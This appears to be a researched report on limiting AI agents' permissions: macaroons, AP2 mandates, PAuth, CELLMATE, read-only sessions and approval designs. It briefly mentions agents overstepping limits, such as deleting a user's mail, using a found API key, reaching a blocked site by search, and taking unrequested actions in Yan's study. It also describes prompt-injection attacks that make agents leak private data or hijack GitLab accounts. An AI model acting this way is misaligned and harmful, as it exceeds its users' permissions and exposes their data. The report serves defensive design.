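1. The app adds five conditions: the operation is "place order" (c₁), the item is one of two kinds of paper she has bought before (c₂), the total is at most $30 (c₃), the delivery address is 12 Mill Lane (c₄), and the time is before 6 p.m. today (c₅).
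2. It computes the signatures s₁ to s₅ in turn, and gives the agent the identifier, the five conditions and s₅. It keeps s₀ to itself and deletes s₁ to s₄.
3. The agent finds paper for $24 including delivery and sends the order with the macaroon.
4. The shop recomputes the signature, checks the conditions and accepts the order.

| The agent's request | The shop's response |
|---|---|
| Paper for $24, to 12 Mill Lane | Accepts |
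| Paper for $48, to 12 Mill Lane | Refuses because of c₃ |
| A $24 gift card | Refuses because of c₂ |
| Paper for $24, to another address | Refuses because of c₄ |
| A change of password | Refuses because of c₁ |
| The same $24 order again | Accepts |

The last row is a problem because the conditions apply to each request separately. The app could add an order reference as a sixth condition, but the shop would then have to record which references it had already accepted.

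The price limit has to cover the whole bill, since fees and a tip more than doubled the cost of Fowler's eggs. The address condition contains the address itself, rather than referring to "the saved address", because someone with another way into the account could change the saved address before the agent places the order.

The agent must never hold the original macaroon. With s₀, it could present the identifier without any conditions, and the shop would accept any request on the account. Even s₂ would let it drop the limits on price, address and time, so the app has to add the conditions somewhere the agent can't read. As with a narrow token, the limits are also pointless if the agent can find a broader credential or has a login cookie for the shop.

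A condition can also require proof from another service, which Birgisson and colleagues call a third-party caveat. The proof is a second macaroon, which may be valid for only a few seconds. A login service could supply it after checking who the user is, or an app on her phone could do so after she confirms the order.

Macaroons are fast enough to be practical. In the researchers' Python version, adding a condition took about 55 microseconds and checking a macaroon took about 96. Their main restriction is that only the issuing service can check them, because checking requires the root key, and anyone with that key could forge a macaroon. Public-key signatures would remove this restriction but are slower. On the test server, an RSA signature took 458 microseconds, while an HMAC, which macaroons use, took 2.8.

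The bigger obstacle is that each service has to issue macaroons and interpret their conditions. In a presentation on macaroons, Madden (2024) gives several reasons not to use them, including that they have no standard and that few people like the main software library. He also explains how an OAuth token can carry its usual limits, such as scope and expiry, as macaroon conditions, so a service could add macaroons to its existing OAuth system.

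### Payment mandates

For purchases, Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025. The current specification, AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, divides the user's permission into two signed documents. The checkout mandate covers what the agent may buy, and the merchant checks it. The payment mandate covers what the agent may pay, and the company that supplies the payment credential checks it. (Older descriptions, such as CMSWire's *Google Pushes Standards for Agentic AI Commerce With AP2*, use the terms "intent mandate" and "cart mandate".)

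A user who is present can approve the final basket herself. If she will be away, she approves limits in advance. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* gives the example of buying a pair of shoes when the price drops below $100:

1. The agent drafts "open" mandates that contain the limits. A trusted screen, which must run on ordinary code without a language model, displays them to the user. She confirms, for example with a fingerprint, and the software behind the screen signs them.
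2. The open mandates name the agent's public key, so a thief who copies them can't use them without the matching private key. They should also expire as soon as the task allows. The sample mandate lasts one hour.
3. The agent fills a basket, and the merchant signs it. The agent then signs "closed" mandates for that exact basket.
4. The credential company compares the payment with the user's limits. It may also obtain a token from the card network that is valid only for this purchase.
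5. The merchant compares the basket with the limits and takes the payment.

These comparisons must also run in ordinary code, so planted text that misleads the agent can't change their results. The user still has to read the open mandates before confirming them, because the agent drafted them.

The checkout mandate has two built-in kinds of limit: a list of allowed merchants and a list of acceptable items with quantities. In one example, the user wants one pair of shoes, either red or blue, and one pair of socks. A basket that contains both pairs of shoes or lacks socks fails the check. The budget belongs in the payment mandate. Neither checkout limit fixes the delivery address, so a merchant that checked only these two would accept an order for the right paper even if the address was wrong. Developers can define further kinds of limit, and the paper order would need one for the address.

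Version 0.2 of AP2 came out in April 2026, according to Eco's *AP2 Agent Payments Protocol Explained*. That month, Google donated the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops login standards. Card networks were among AP2's early supporters, but use is still limited. Lumar's *AP2* (2026), a page by a website-analysis company, described adoption in July 2026 as "early pilots" and said nobody had measured it independently.

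### PAuth

A limit is harder to set when the amount depends on something the agent has to look up. If a user says, "Pay a quarter of my Citi balance using my Chase account," nobody knows the amount until Citi supplies the balance. *Beyond OAuth* proposes a system for such cases called PAuth, short for Precise Task-Scoped Implicit Authorization. Each service works out from the user's own words which calls it should expect:

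1. The user signs the text of the task, and the agent's software sends it to both banks.
2. At Chase, a language model translates the task into a short program. Ordinary code then extracts the part that determines Chase's payment, which is a transfer to Citi of the Citi balance divided by four. The paper calls this extract a slice.
3. The agent requests the balance from Citi. Citi returns $400 in a signed "envelope" that records both the value and where it came from.
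4. The agent sends Chase a payment request with the envelope attached. Chase checks Citi's signature, divides 400 by 4 and compares the result with the requested amount.

Chase accepts a $100 payment to Citi without asking the user, but it asks if the agent requests $101 or a payment to someone else. The agent can't change the balance because it can't forge Citi's signature, and it can't change the task because the user signed it.

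The same method works for longer chains. In one test task, the agent must buy the cheapest item under $80. The bank accepts the payment only if signed values from the shop show that the item was within budget, that the shop added it to the cart, and that the payment equals the cart's total.

### The PAuth test results

The researchers tested PAuth on their own benchmark, AuthBench. They adapted most of its 100 tasks from AgentDojo, an existing security test, and added five shopping tasks. They also created 634 calls that the tasks didn't justify. These calls changed an amount or recipient, used an unnecessary tool or skipped a condition.

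PAuth accepted all 100 tasks and blocked all 634 calls. When a call is blocked, the service asks the user to approve it, so a user who approves without reading would still let it through.

The first figure is for tasks that the researchers had reworded where necessary to make them precise. With the original wording, only 71 of the 100 ran without a question. The other 29 left out a detail or referred to information elsewhere. For example, one task was to add a new colleague to the "necessary channels" in Slack. The reworded version included her name and email address and specified two channels.

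The 634 blocked calls mostly confirm that the comparison works as designed, because an exact check rejects any changed amount if the rule is correct. The more informative result is that the models translated all 100 tasks correctly, which two authors confirmed by inspecting the slices. With no errors in 100 tasks, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3% at 95% confidence, and most real requests are less precise than these tasks.

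Translating a task cost between 0.2 and 3.8 cents, depending on the model and the kind of task, and every service involved has to pay this.

### Can finer permissions do the same job?

*Beyond OAuth* argues that scopes, however fine, cannot adequately limit an action's amount and recipient. A service would need a separate scope for every combination of the two and would have to divide amounts into ranges. Some values also don't exist until the task is under way.

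A fixed menu of scopes such as "transfer up to $500" is poorly suited to these limits because there are too many combinations and ranges to list. A Rich Authorization Request or a macaroon avoids this problem by letting a program fill in the amount and recipient. For example, the single condition "at most $30" covers every price up to $30, so the shop doesn't have to list them.

*Beyond OAuth* also objects that Rich Authorization Requests would require the user to approve each call separately, but a single request can cover more than one action. One of the standard's examples combines access to account information with a payment, and the user can approve both at once. However, she can't approve an exact amount in advance if it depends on an earlier step.

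For the Citi payment, she could let the agent read the balance first and then approve a request for exactly $100. That takes a second approval, and she would have to notice if the request was for $101. She could instead set a limit of $150 at the start, which would allow an overpayment of up to $50.

Macaroons can also do more than *Beyond OAuth* suggests when it describes caveats as concrete limits fixed in advance. With a third-party caveat, another service can check a condition when the agent makes the request, and Birgisson and colleagues also describe conditions that refer to values in other macaroons. In principle, a caveat could require Citi to confirm that the payment is a quarter of the balance. Somebody would have to program that check, however, whereas PAuth derives it from the user's sentence.

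### What PAuth depends on

PAuth needs an unambiguous task, and *Beyond OAuth* treats ambiguity as a separate problem. It suggests that the agent fill in missing details, such as replacing "the third email address in my contacts file" with the actual address, and highlight them for the user to confirm. But a misled agent could insert an attacker's address, which the user would have to notice. The paper criticises systems that ask users to confirm every call, because people stop reading the requests, yet it assumes that users will carefully review every task. One review per task is still more realistic than one per call, since 26 of the 100 tasks required at least five calls.

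The service's model must also translate the task correctly. *Beyond OAuth* argues that a mistranslation will usually cause only an unnecessary question, because a wrong rule is unlikely to match an attacker's call by chance. This argument is weaker when the agent itself makes a mistake. If the agent and the bank use the same model, both may misread a sentence in the same way, and the bank will then accept the wrong payment.

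PAuth also assumes that each service reports its own data truthfully. It can stop an agent from inventing a Citi balance, but it can't detect a false balance from Citi itself.

Wide adoption may be the hardest condition to meet. Each service needs a language model, the PAuth software and the other services' public keys. Services can adopt it one at a time, but if Citi doesn't sign the balance, Chase has nothing to verify. A company could instead run a trusted proxy that performs the checks for an ordinary website, but the proxy would hold the OAuth tokens, and security would depend on it. Every participating service also sees the full text of the task, including parts that concern other services.

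### Spending caps

If the user gives her agent a prepaid card with $30 on it and removes her own card from the shop account, the agent can't spend more than $30. The card company enforces the limit at every shop that accepts the card. The shops don't have to change anything, and nobody has to translate the task into rules. The card limits only the amount, so the agent could still buy a gift card instead of paper or send the order to a stranger's address.

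*Beyond OAuth* points out that a cap of $500 per transaction doesn't give an agent told to pay $100 permission to pay $499. Caps are still useful, but this is a good reason to set them close to the expected price. A cap per transaction also doesn't limit total spending, since ten payments of $499 would come to $4,990. To limit the total, someone has to track how much the agent has already spent.

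The more precise methods don't fully solve this problem either. The sample request for €123.50 doesn't specify how many times the agent may make the payment. AP2 forbids an agent to present another open mandate unless the previous one was rejected, but it relies on the agent to obey this rule. PAuth checks each call against its rules but doesn't mark a rule as used, and *Beyond OAuth* leaves it to each service to stop an agent from replaying a call from another session. Surapani and colleagues reviewed 89 sources on agent authorization and named limits on accumulated actions as one of the two main gaps.

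A shop can stop a repeated order for paper by accepting each order reference only once. It can't enforce a monthly budget across several shops, because it doesn't see the other purchases. The card company sees them if the agent always pays with the same card.

For actions that don't involve money, the service itself needs to limit how many the agent can take. If Yue's mail provider had allowed her agent to delete at most 20 messages a day, she would have had time to reach her computer before it deleted any more.

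## Limits for sites that offer only a login

If a shop doesn't issue narrow tokens and a user's agent works through her login, something other than the credential has to limit the agent. The browser is a convenient place to do this because the agent's requests pass through it before they reach the shop. *CELLMATE* (Meng, Feng and colleagues, 2025) describes a browser extension that inspects those requests and blocks the ones a task doesn't need.

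### Why rules about clicks fail

Restricting a browser agent's clicks and keystrokes doesn't work well because the effect of a click depends on the page. Clicking the same position on the screen can open a message on one page and delete it on the next, so a rule that allows clicks only at certain positions would not reliably prevent deletions.

Rules about where the agent may go aren't much better. When Meng and colleagues stopped an agent from going directly to Hacker News, a discussion site, it searched for the site on DuckDuckGo and clicked the result. An agent can reach most pages in so many ways that nobody could list and block them all.

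The request that reaches the server is easier to interpret. When someone adds an SSH key on GitLab, a site that hosts code, the browser sends a POST request to an address ending in `/user_settings/ssh_keys`, whichever menu or link led there. (A POST request sends data to the server, while a GET request asks for something, such as a page.)

### How CELLMATE checks an agent's requests

In one of the researchers' examples, a user asks an agent to view her Amazon cart and place the order if the total is under $50.

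1. Before she uses the agent, the site's developers or a trusted third party write an "agent sitemap". Each entry matches a kind of request, identified by its type, address and body, to a named action. In the researchers' sample map for Amazon, a GET request for the cart page is `ViewCart`, and a POST request to the address that completes an order is `PlaceOrder`.
2. Developers or third parties also write a set of policies for the site. One policy allows `ViewCart`. Another allows `PlaceOrder` if the total doesn't exceed a chosen amount.
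3. When the user gives her task, a language model works out which sites it involves. For each site, the model then selects the smallest set of policies that covers the task and fills in the amount, here 50. It sees only her request and the policies, so text planted on a web page can't influence the choice.
4. The extension shows her the selected policies, which she can change before confirming.
5. As the agent works, the extension intercepts every request, finds the matching action and applies the policy.

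The order request may not contain the total, so the extension reads it from the checkout page. It saves the total because that page disappears before the browser sends the order. If an agent changed a quantity and immediately checked out, the saved total could be out of date, so the prototype slows down rapid changes.

CELLMATE can count matching requests and allow only one order, which a macaroon's conditions can't do by themselves. CELLMATE also blocks requests to sites unrelated to the task, except listed supporting servers, such as those that supply Amazon's images.

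A map of the invented shop would cover its 40 operations. For the task of getting last month's invoices, the extension would allow only the two reads needed, and the shop's server wouldn't have to change. A condition could also exclude invoices from other months if the date appears in the request or on the page.

### Tests of blocking and policy selection

Meng and colleagues tested the blocking with WASP, a benchmark of planted instructions for browser agents. Its attacks were too weak for a demanding test, succeeding in less than 17% of attempts on OpenAI's o1 and less than 7% on the other models they tried. Meng and colleagues therefore replaced the agent with 12 scripts, one for each of the benchmark's attacker goals on GitLab, such as deleting a project, stealing access tokens and adding the attacker's SSH key. Each script carried out the attacker's steps directly, as a completely hijacked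 agent would.

The user's tasks were to comment on an issue (a report about a problem in a project) and to upvote one. The model correctly selected policies for reading and writing issues, and CELLMATE blocked all 12 attacks.

None of those attacks could succeed by only reading or writing issues, so the result mainly confirms that the extension enforces its rules. The researchers left out WASP's Reddit attacks because they mostly involve harmful comments, which any policy that permits comments would allow. The scripts tested only blocking, not how often a real agent could finish its work under the same policies.

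A broader test of policy selection covered 149 shopping tasks, 36 travel tasks and 24 tasks on code-hosting sites. GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 each chose exactly the right policies for more than 94% of the tasks in every category. Some mistakes gave the agent too much access and others too little. One model, asked to put a sofa costing less than $300 on a wish list, chose a policy for adding items to the shopping cart, apparently because that policy had a price limit.

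The models had more trouble filling in amounts and other details. On the 32 shopping tasks that required this, they got both the policies and the details right 81% to 97% of the time. The researchers had rewritten the tasks to name the site and include realistic limits, so real requests may produce more errors. A user who notices a mistake can correct it at the confirmation step.

CELLMATE added a modest delay. A series of 11 page visits on GitLab took an average of 13.93 seconds without it. With a map of 100 entries, the series took 14.94 seconds, or 7.25% longer, and with 300 entries, 16.02 seconds, or 15% longer. An agent usually spends more time waiting for its model than for pages, so a user might not notice the delay.

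### What CELLMATE depends on

CELLMATE may add no protection for an operation that the map omits or mislabels. The researchers wrote their GitLab map by hand and included 51 operations on projects, while GitLab documents roughly 190 operations in its API. Someone also has to update the map whenever the site changes the relevant requests.

Sites may be slow to write maps, as they were to adopt the fixed address for password changes. But outsiders could write them instead, as volunteers do with the lists that ad blockers use. This is an advantage over tokens, which only the service can issue.

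Meng and colleagues also require each site's policies to be ordered so that the narrowest suitable one is unambiguous. Xu's BigQuery example, which has two minimal scopes, suggests that this will sometimes be difficult. CELLMATE grants no permissions for vague tasks such as "Purchase a coffee maker", which doesn't name a shop.

Many sites use WebSockets, connections that stay open and carry a stream of messages, for live updates. CELLMATE doesn't check these messages, which often have a format specific to the site. CELLMATE also assumes that the agent can't change browser settings, use developer tools or read local files. An agent that found an API key in a file, as the one at PocketOS did, could send requests from outside the browser.

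CELLMATE doesn't track where the information in a request came from, so if the policies let an agent read a private project and comment on a public one, the agent can copy private code into the comment.

### A read-only session that the agent can't unlock

A shop can enforce a limit more reliably on its own server, because every request ends up there. One simple design is a read-only session:

1. The user logs in and turns on read-only mode. The shop records the setting with her session on its server, and her cookie stays the same.
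2. She lets the agent use the browser. The shop checks the setting before each operation and refuses all 22 that change something.
3. To unlock the session, she has to enter a secret that the agent doesn't have, such as a PIN she has memorised.

This resembles GitHub's sudo mode, except that a read-only session would cover every change.

The secret must not be stored in the browser's saved passwords or in any mailbox the agent can read. The agent also must not be able to log out and start an ordinary session with a saved password. The shop could prevent this by asking for the same secret at every new login from that browser.

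A read-only session allows 16 operations that the invoice task doesn't need, compared with 7 for the `orders:read` token. However, the user can turn on a read-only session without knowing which permissions the task requires.

### Why blocking POST requests isn't enough

A developer might try to create a read-only mode by blocking all POST requests. This is easy to do, but the type of a request is only a rough guide to its effect. These requests could all exist at the invented shop:

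| Request | Type | Result of blocking POST |
|---|---|---|
| Search for orders between two dates | POST | Blocks a harmless search |
| Open a link that cancels a subscription | GET | Allows the cancellation |
| Delete a saved address | DELETE | Allows the deletion |
| Place an order | POST | Blocks the order |

Developers often use POST for searches because a long list of search criteria doesn't fit well in a web address. Some services accept every operation as a POST request to a single address, with the operation's name in the body. A filter that checks only the request type can't distinguish reading a record from deleting it on those services.

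GET requests aren't supposed to change anything, but some sites break this convention. Blocking DELETE and other request types that normally make changes would fix the third row of the table but not the first two.

CELLMATE avoids the problem because its map connects each request to its effect. In the sample map, updating the cart and placing an order are both POST requests but go to different addresses, so a policy can allow one without the other.

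Defining "read-only" by effects still requires some judgment, because opening an email may mark it as read and viewing a product may add it to the account's browsing history. A sensible read-only mode would allow these side effects but block anything that spends money, contacts another person or changes what the owner has saved.

### How read-only access leaks data

An agent in a read-only session can still see the user's saved addresses and past orders. An attacker could plant text that instructs the agent to open a page on the attacker's site and include the user's home address in the URL. The attacker's server would record the request. Nothing at the shop would change, and the shop wouldn't receive the request that leaks the data.

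Meng and colleagues describe a similar attack on OpenAI's Operator. A user asked the agent to investigate a GitHub issue. The issue contained instructions to find her private email address on Hacker News, where she was logged in, and send it to an outside site. A read-only session on Hacker News wouldn't have helped, because the agent only had to read the address there.

The browser can make such leaks harder. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes a design called Agent Origin Sets, which gives the agent two lists of sites for each task. The agent can read sites on the first list, and both read and act on sites on the second. It can pass what it has read only to sites on the second list. In Chrome, any web address the model writes must also be a known public one, which makes it hard to hide private data in an address.

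Chrome's first version tracked only the list of sites where the agent could act. Even the full design would allow leaks between sites that the task requires. An agent that reads an order at the shop and posts a question on a public forum could include the customer's address in the question.

Using any agent involves some exposure. As Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026) points out, a user loses control of whatever her browser sends to the company that runs the model.

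### Delegated session keys

A site could also let the agent log in as itself, with its own limits. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Access Controlled Website Interaction for Agentic AI with Delegated Critical Tasks*, built a website and an authorization service that work this way:

1. The user sets which personal details each of her agents may see on the site.
2. She asks the authorization service for a session key for one agent and states how far she trusts it: high, medium or low. The service creates the key but gives her only its identifier.
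3. She passes the identifier to the agent, which requests the key. The service checks that the agent belongs to the right trust group and issues the key to it only once.
4. The site displays a random 32-digit value. The agent combines it with the key using HMAC, the function behind macaroons, and submits the result with the key's identifier.
5. The site gets the key from the authorization service, repeats the calculation and logs the agent in if the results match.
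6. The site refuses requests outside the user's settings and ends the session when its time runs out. In the example, a highly trusted agent gets two hours and an agent with low trust gets five minutes.

The site identifies the agent making each request, so its log can separate the agent's actions from the user's. Ending the agent's session doesn't log her out. The agent never needs her password or cookie.

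In the tests, an agent with low trust could read the user's email address but got a 403 error when it requested her phone number. The service also refused agents from the wrong group and second requests for the same key. Each condition had only five trials, all on a mock website, and the trials tested access to personal details rather than purchase limits. Kim and Kim leave a formal proof of the design's security to future work.

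Successful runs took an average of 127 to 140 seconds, from starting the agent to receiving the data. That includes the language model's time, so it doesn't measure the delay caused by session keys alone. The bigger drawback is that each site has to add a second way to log in and connect to an authorization service. A site willing to do that could offer OAuth tokens instead, although session keys let the agent keep using ordinary web pages.

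### Signed-out browsers, profiles, site lists and second accounts

Simpler measures need little or no work from the site, but most of them don't distinguish between operations on the same account.

| Measure | What it prevents | What the agent can still do at the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Signed-out browser | Use of any account | Look at products and prices |
| Separate profile, signed in only to the shop | Use of her other logins | All 40 operations |
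| Allow list with only the shop on it | Visits to other sites | All 40 operations |
| Second shop account for the agent | Use of her main account | Whatever the second account allows |

A signed-out browser is the safest choice for public information. Fowler's agent could have looked up egg prices without a login on any shop that displays them publicly, and it would have had no saved card to use. However, it couldn't have downloaded his invoices, because that requires a login.

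A separate profile and an allow list work well together because the profile keeps the agent out of the user's other accounts and the list stops it from visiting an attacker's site.

If a site supports roles, a second account can limit which operations the agent can perform. For example, a user can often share a calendar with another account that can view events but not change them. At a shop without roles, a second account with a $30 gift balance and no card lets the agent reorder paper without access to the user's past purchases. The agent can't find old invoices through that account, but the user could forward only the invoice emails to a mailbox set up for the agent.

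### What current browser agents offer

Several agents start with the user's existing logins. Microsoft says that Copilot in its Edge browser uses the browser's cookies, so it is automatically signed in to the same sites as the user. To avoid this, Microsoft suggests deleting all cookies or starting with a new profile. Copilot can't use saved passwords, autofill or payment details. According to Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse*, its agent can use any site the user can, including those where the user is signed in. According to OpenAI's *Codex Chrome extension*, the company's extension for Chrome is for tasks that need the user's signed-in browser.

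Other products keep the agent's logins separate from the user's. OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* describes a browser on a remote computer with its own cookies, where the user must sign in to each site again. OpenAI's *Using the built-in browser in the ChatGPT desktop app* says that this browser doesn't use the user's Chrome profile. Brave gives its agent an isolated profile automatically, but the feature is experimental and available only in a test version. Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely* recommends a profile without sensitive accounts but leaves the user to set one up.

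If the agent needs accounts, a separate browser doesn't stay signed out for long. OpenAI's cloud browser keeps logins for later tasks until they expire or the user clears them. AWS's *Using browser profiles* presents saved logins as a benefit, because an agent can return to a site without anyone signing in again.

OpenAI has moved away from signed-out agents. An earlier version of its cloud browser refused all logins and payments, and OpenAI said tasks would stop if a site required either. *Using Ask ChatGPT sidebar and ChatGPT agent on Atlas* describes a logged-out mode in OpenAI's Atlas browser that used no existing cookies. OpenAI's *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work* gave 9 August 2026 as the date Atlas would stop working. A user can still get a signed-out agent by using the cloud browser without logging in to anything.

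Many browser agents use lists to control which sites the agent can visit. OpenAI's cloud browser asks before visiting a new site by default, and the user can allow or block individual sites. OpenAI's Chrome extension has similar lists. Microsoft's *Considerations for Safe Agentic Browsing* (2025) describes a preview of Edge's agent that has a default list of approved sites and a strict mode in which the user approves every site. Companies can restrict Claude to an allow list, according to Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide*.

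Permission for a site usually covers far more than one operation. Anthropic's guide warns that Claude may take unintended actions across a site if the user chooses "always allow" for it. Anthropic also prohibits some actions on every site, including purchases and permanent deletions. Like Operator's approval step, this rule depends on the agent's own model and software.

Perplexity's Comet browser appears to come closer to a read-only mode. Morales writes in *Managing Comet Assistant permissions* that a company's administrators can set the agent's level of access to each site. The "Read Only" setting stops the agent from filling out forms, according to a secondhand quotation in eonist's *pplx-problem* (2026). If that is all the setting does, the agent could still make a change with a single click.

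### The move away from shared bank logins

Banks have dealt with a similar problem. Budgeting apps and data aggregators, which collect information from people's bank accounts, often asked customers for their online banking passwords, then logged in as the customer and copied data from the pages. This practice is known as screen scraping. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) calls it risky because it lets companies access data "indiscriminately". A budgeting app that needed only a list of transactions got a login that might also allow transfers.

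The alternative is a data interface that gives an approved company only certain information. Consumer Finance Monitor's *Open Banking Regulation in 2026* (2026) says such access is typically read-only. In October 2024 the CFPB issued a rule requiring many US banks to provide data electronically to customers and to companies those customers authorize. Congressional Research Service's *Access to Consumer Financial Data* lists 24 months of transactions, account terms and personal account information among the data covered. The rule also let companies use the data only for the purpose the customer had requested.

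The rule would have required the largest institutions to comply by April 2026, but a federal court has barred the CFPB from enforcing it while the agency reconsiders the rule, according to Cozen O'Connor's *Section 1033 Compliance Date* (2026). The CFPB sent a new proposal for White House review in August, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB Sends New Section 1033 Open Banking Proposal to OIRA for Review* (2026). Similar requirements are fairly common in Europe.

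Screen scraping was still common when the CFPB issued its rule, so a safer interface doesn't mean that everyone will stop using logins. A bank also has a narrower problem than a shop that wants to admit agents, because a budgeting app needs only read access, whereas an agent that reorders paper has to make a purchase. Even so, the bank data from these interfaces isn't harmless, since companies can use it to start payments.

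## Who chooses the limits

A regulator can fix in advance what a budgeting app may read, because most such apps need similar data. An agent's tasks keep changing, so someone has to keep deciding what it may do. A program can compute the smallest set of permissions that covers an agent's plan, as MiniScope does, but the plan may go beyond what the user asked for. A person or program still has to judge what the user wants, and there are four common ways to do this.

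| Method | What it asks of the user | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of each action | Read and answer every prompt | She stops reading them |
| Standing rules | Decide in advance which kinds of action to allow or refuse | She writes rules that are too broad, or puts off the decision |
| Review by a model | Describe the task clearly | The model misjudges what she agreed to, and she may not notice |
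| Prediction from past choices | Make enough decisions for the system to learn from | It gets sensitive requests wrong and copies her mistakes |

Products often combine these methods. For example, a standing rule can require the agent to ask first, and a reviewing model can pass doubtful cases to the user.

### Approval fatigue

An agent that asks before each action does nothing without the user's consent, but people who see many prompts tend to start approving them without much thought, which is known as approval fatigue. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts. That figure alone is only weak evidence of approval fatigue, since most prompts concern harmless commands that users are right to approve.

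A test with 1,053 paid professional testers is better evidence. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's reviewing model blocked 89% of the same commands.

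Anthropic published these results to support its decision to make model review the default. The testers also had none of their own code or data at risk, so people working on real projects might refuse more often. But that doesn't explain the decline during a session, because the testers had just as little at risk at the start.

Many users avoid prompts by writing very broad rules. Anthropic reports that 5% allow any shell command, and another 43% allow any program in a language such as Python. A Python program can delete files or send them to a stranger, so a user who writes the second kind of rule just to stop approving her own test scripts has approved almost everything. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the permission checks turned off.

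### A comparison of three designs

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) compared three ways of supervising an agent in a study of 113 people without software backgrounds. Each participant spent a simulated day with an assistant that sorted an inbox and calendar, arranged a trip to the airport and finished travel plans.

The assistant attempted the same 18 actions for everyone. The user's requests required 11 of them. The other seven were overreach, meaning they went beyond the requests: calling the airport, adding $12 travel insurance, permanently deleting an old timesheet, reading bank transactions, posting publicly about the trip, buying a $25 lounge pass and reading private messages.

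- With per-action approval, 34 participants allowed or denied all 18 actions.
- With model review, Claude Sonnet 5 had judged each action before the study. It let eight run and referred ten to the 44 participants in this group, including all seven overreach actions.
- With standing rules, 35 participants first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something and accessing private information. Five harmless actions, such as looking up the travel time to the airport, fell outside these categories and ran automatically.

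| Result | Per-action approval | Model review | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overreach actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Prompts per participant | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Time spent on permissions | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |
| Overreach prompts that participants approved | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |

Yan found that standing rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than per-action approval and 14.5 points less than model review, after adjusting for the particular actions and their order. Only the first difference remained statistically significant after a correction for multiple comparisons. Most of the required actions went ahead in all three designs, so the groups that blocked more overreach didn't do it by refusing everything.

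The rules reduced the number of prompts from 18.0 to 10.9, but they didn't reliably save time, because participants had to set them first. The saving would probably grow over weeks of use, since a user sets each rule only once.

### Why the standing rules blocked so little

Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. Sixteen of the 35 chose "ask" for all four categories. An "ask" rule decides nothing in advance, so its effect depends on what the user does when the prompt appears:

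share of overreach blocked = n + a × d

Here n is the share of overreach actions that "never" rules cover, a is the share that "ask" rules cover, and d is the share of the resulting prompts that the user denies. In Yan's study, "never" rules covered 31 of the 245 overreach actions in this group and "ask" rules covered 199. Participants denied 66 of the 199 resulting prompts, so the total is 12.7% + 81.2% × 33.2% = 39.6%.

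Most of the overreach in the group that used rules came from prompts that people approved. Of the 148 overreach actions that ran, people had approved 133, and the other 15 ran automatically under "allow" rules. If this group had denied prompts as often as the per-action group did (59.7% of the time), it would have blocked about 61% of the overreach, slightly more than the per-action group.

Nobody knows why this group approved so much more. It may be partly because people who disliked a kind of action chose "never" and so didn't see prompts about it, which left more permissive people to answer them. But this can't explain why the agent read private data more often with standing rules (36 of 70 attempts) than with per-action approval (24 of 68), because those counts include every participant, even those who chose "never".

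Both actions in the private data category were overreach, so a "never" rule would have blocked them without interfering with any required work. A rule against all deletions, by contrast, would have stopped the agent from removing a duplicate itinerary as requested. Only 10 of the 35 participants chose "never" for private data, while 23 chose "ask", which was reasonable because they didn't know which actions were coming.

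Participants also sometimes approved the kinds of actions they had earlier ruled out. Before the simulated day, they said how they would want an assistant to handle eight example situations. "Ask" rules later prompted them about 56 overreach actions that matched an example they had answered with "never", and they approved 24 of them.

Users may not notice that they have little protection. Participants reported high control with all three designs, and Yan found no reliable difference between the designs' ratings.

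### The limits of a scripted day

Everyone saw the same scripted actions with the same descriptions, so the study could compare the designs without the agent overreaching more for one group than another, as a real agent might have. The study doesn't measure how often agents overreach, because Yan decided that seven of the 18 actions would do so. It also doesn't measure how people behave after months of prompts, or when the money and messages are their own.

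An action can count as overreach in this study without harming the user. All 31 participants who were asked to approve the call to the airport under an "ask" rule approved it, and many people would be glad of such a call. Someone who approves $12 insurance may want it. The blocking rates therefore measure how well each design kept the agent to the original request, which is only part of what a user cares about. Still, the standing-rules group had the highest approval rate for all seven actions, including reading private messages.

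The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of writing one's own rules, because the designs differed in several ways at once. The four categories were broad, and narrower rules, such as a spending limit, might have led fewer people to choose "ask". Late recruits all went into the standing-rules group, but when Yan repeated the analysis without them, the gaps were slightly larger, at 25.0 and 19.0 points.

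A real system would add errors that the study excluded. To apply a rule such as "never delete", it has to identify which tools delete things. Yan built a program that uses a language model to sort tools by their names, descriptions and inputs. In a test on 120 tools, many deliberately difficult, it missed 14% of the tools that a "never" rule should have blocked and blocked 4% of those it should have left alone. Sending doubtful cases to the user reduced the misses to 11%, but gave the user more prompts to answer.

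### Review by a model

The reviewing model in Yan's study flagged all seven overreach actions but left the decision to people, who approved 46.1% of them. If the model had blocked all ten actions it flagged, it would have prevented every overreach, but it would also have blocked three actions the user needed, including one for her ride to the airport.

Anthropic's auto mode does refuse. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains how it reviews an agent's action:

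1. Some actions skip the review, such as reading a file or editing one inside the project.
2. For the rest, a reviewing model sees the user's messages and the agent's actions. It doesn't see the agent's explanations, which might talk it into a bad decision, or web pages and other material that could contain planted instructions.
3. The model first gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it would block the action, it considers the case again at greater length.
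4. If it still objects, the agent receives the reason and looks for another way to do the task. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, the user takes over.

The review wrongly blocked 0.4% of the harmless actions among 10,000 real actions by Anthropic employees' agents. It missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone too far, though with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewing model identified the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had consented. For example, it might treat a request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) as permission to overwrite the project's history.

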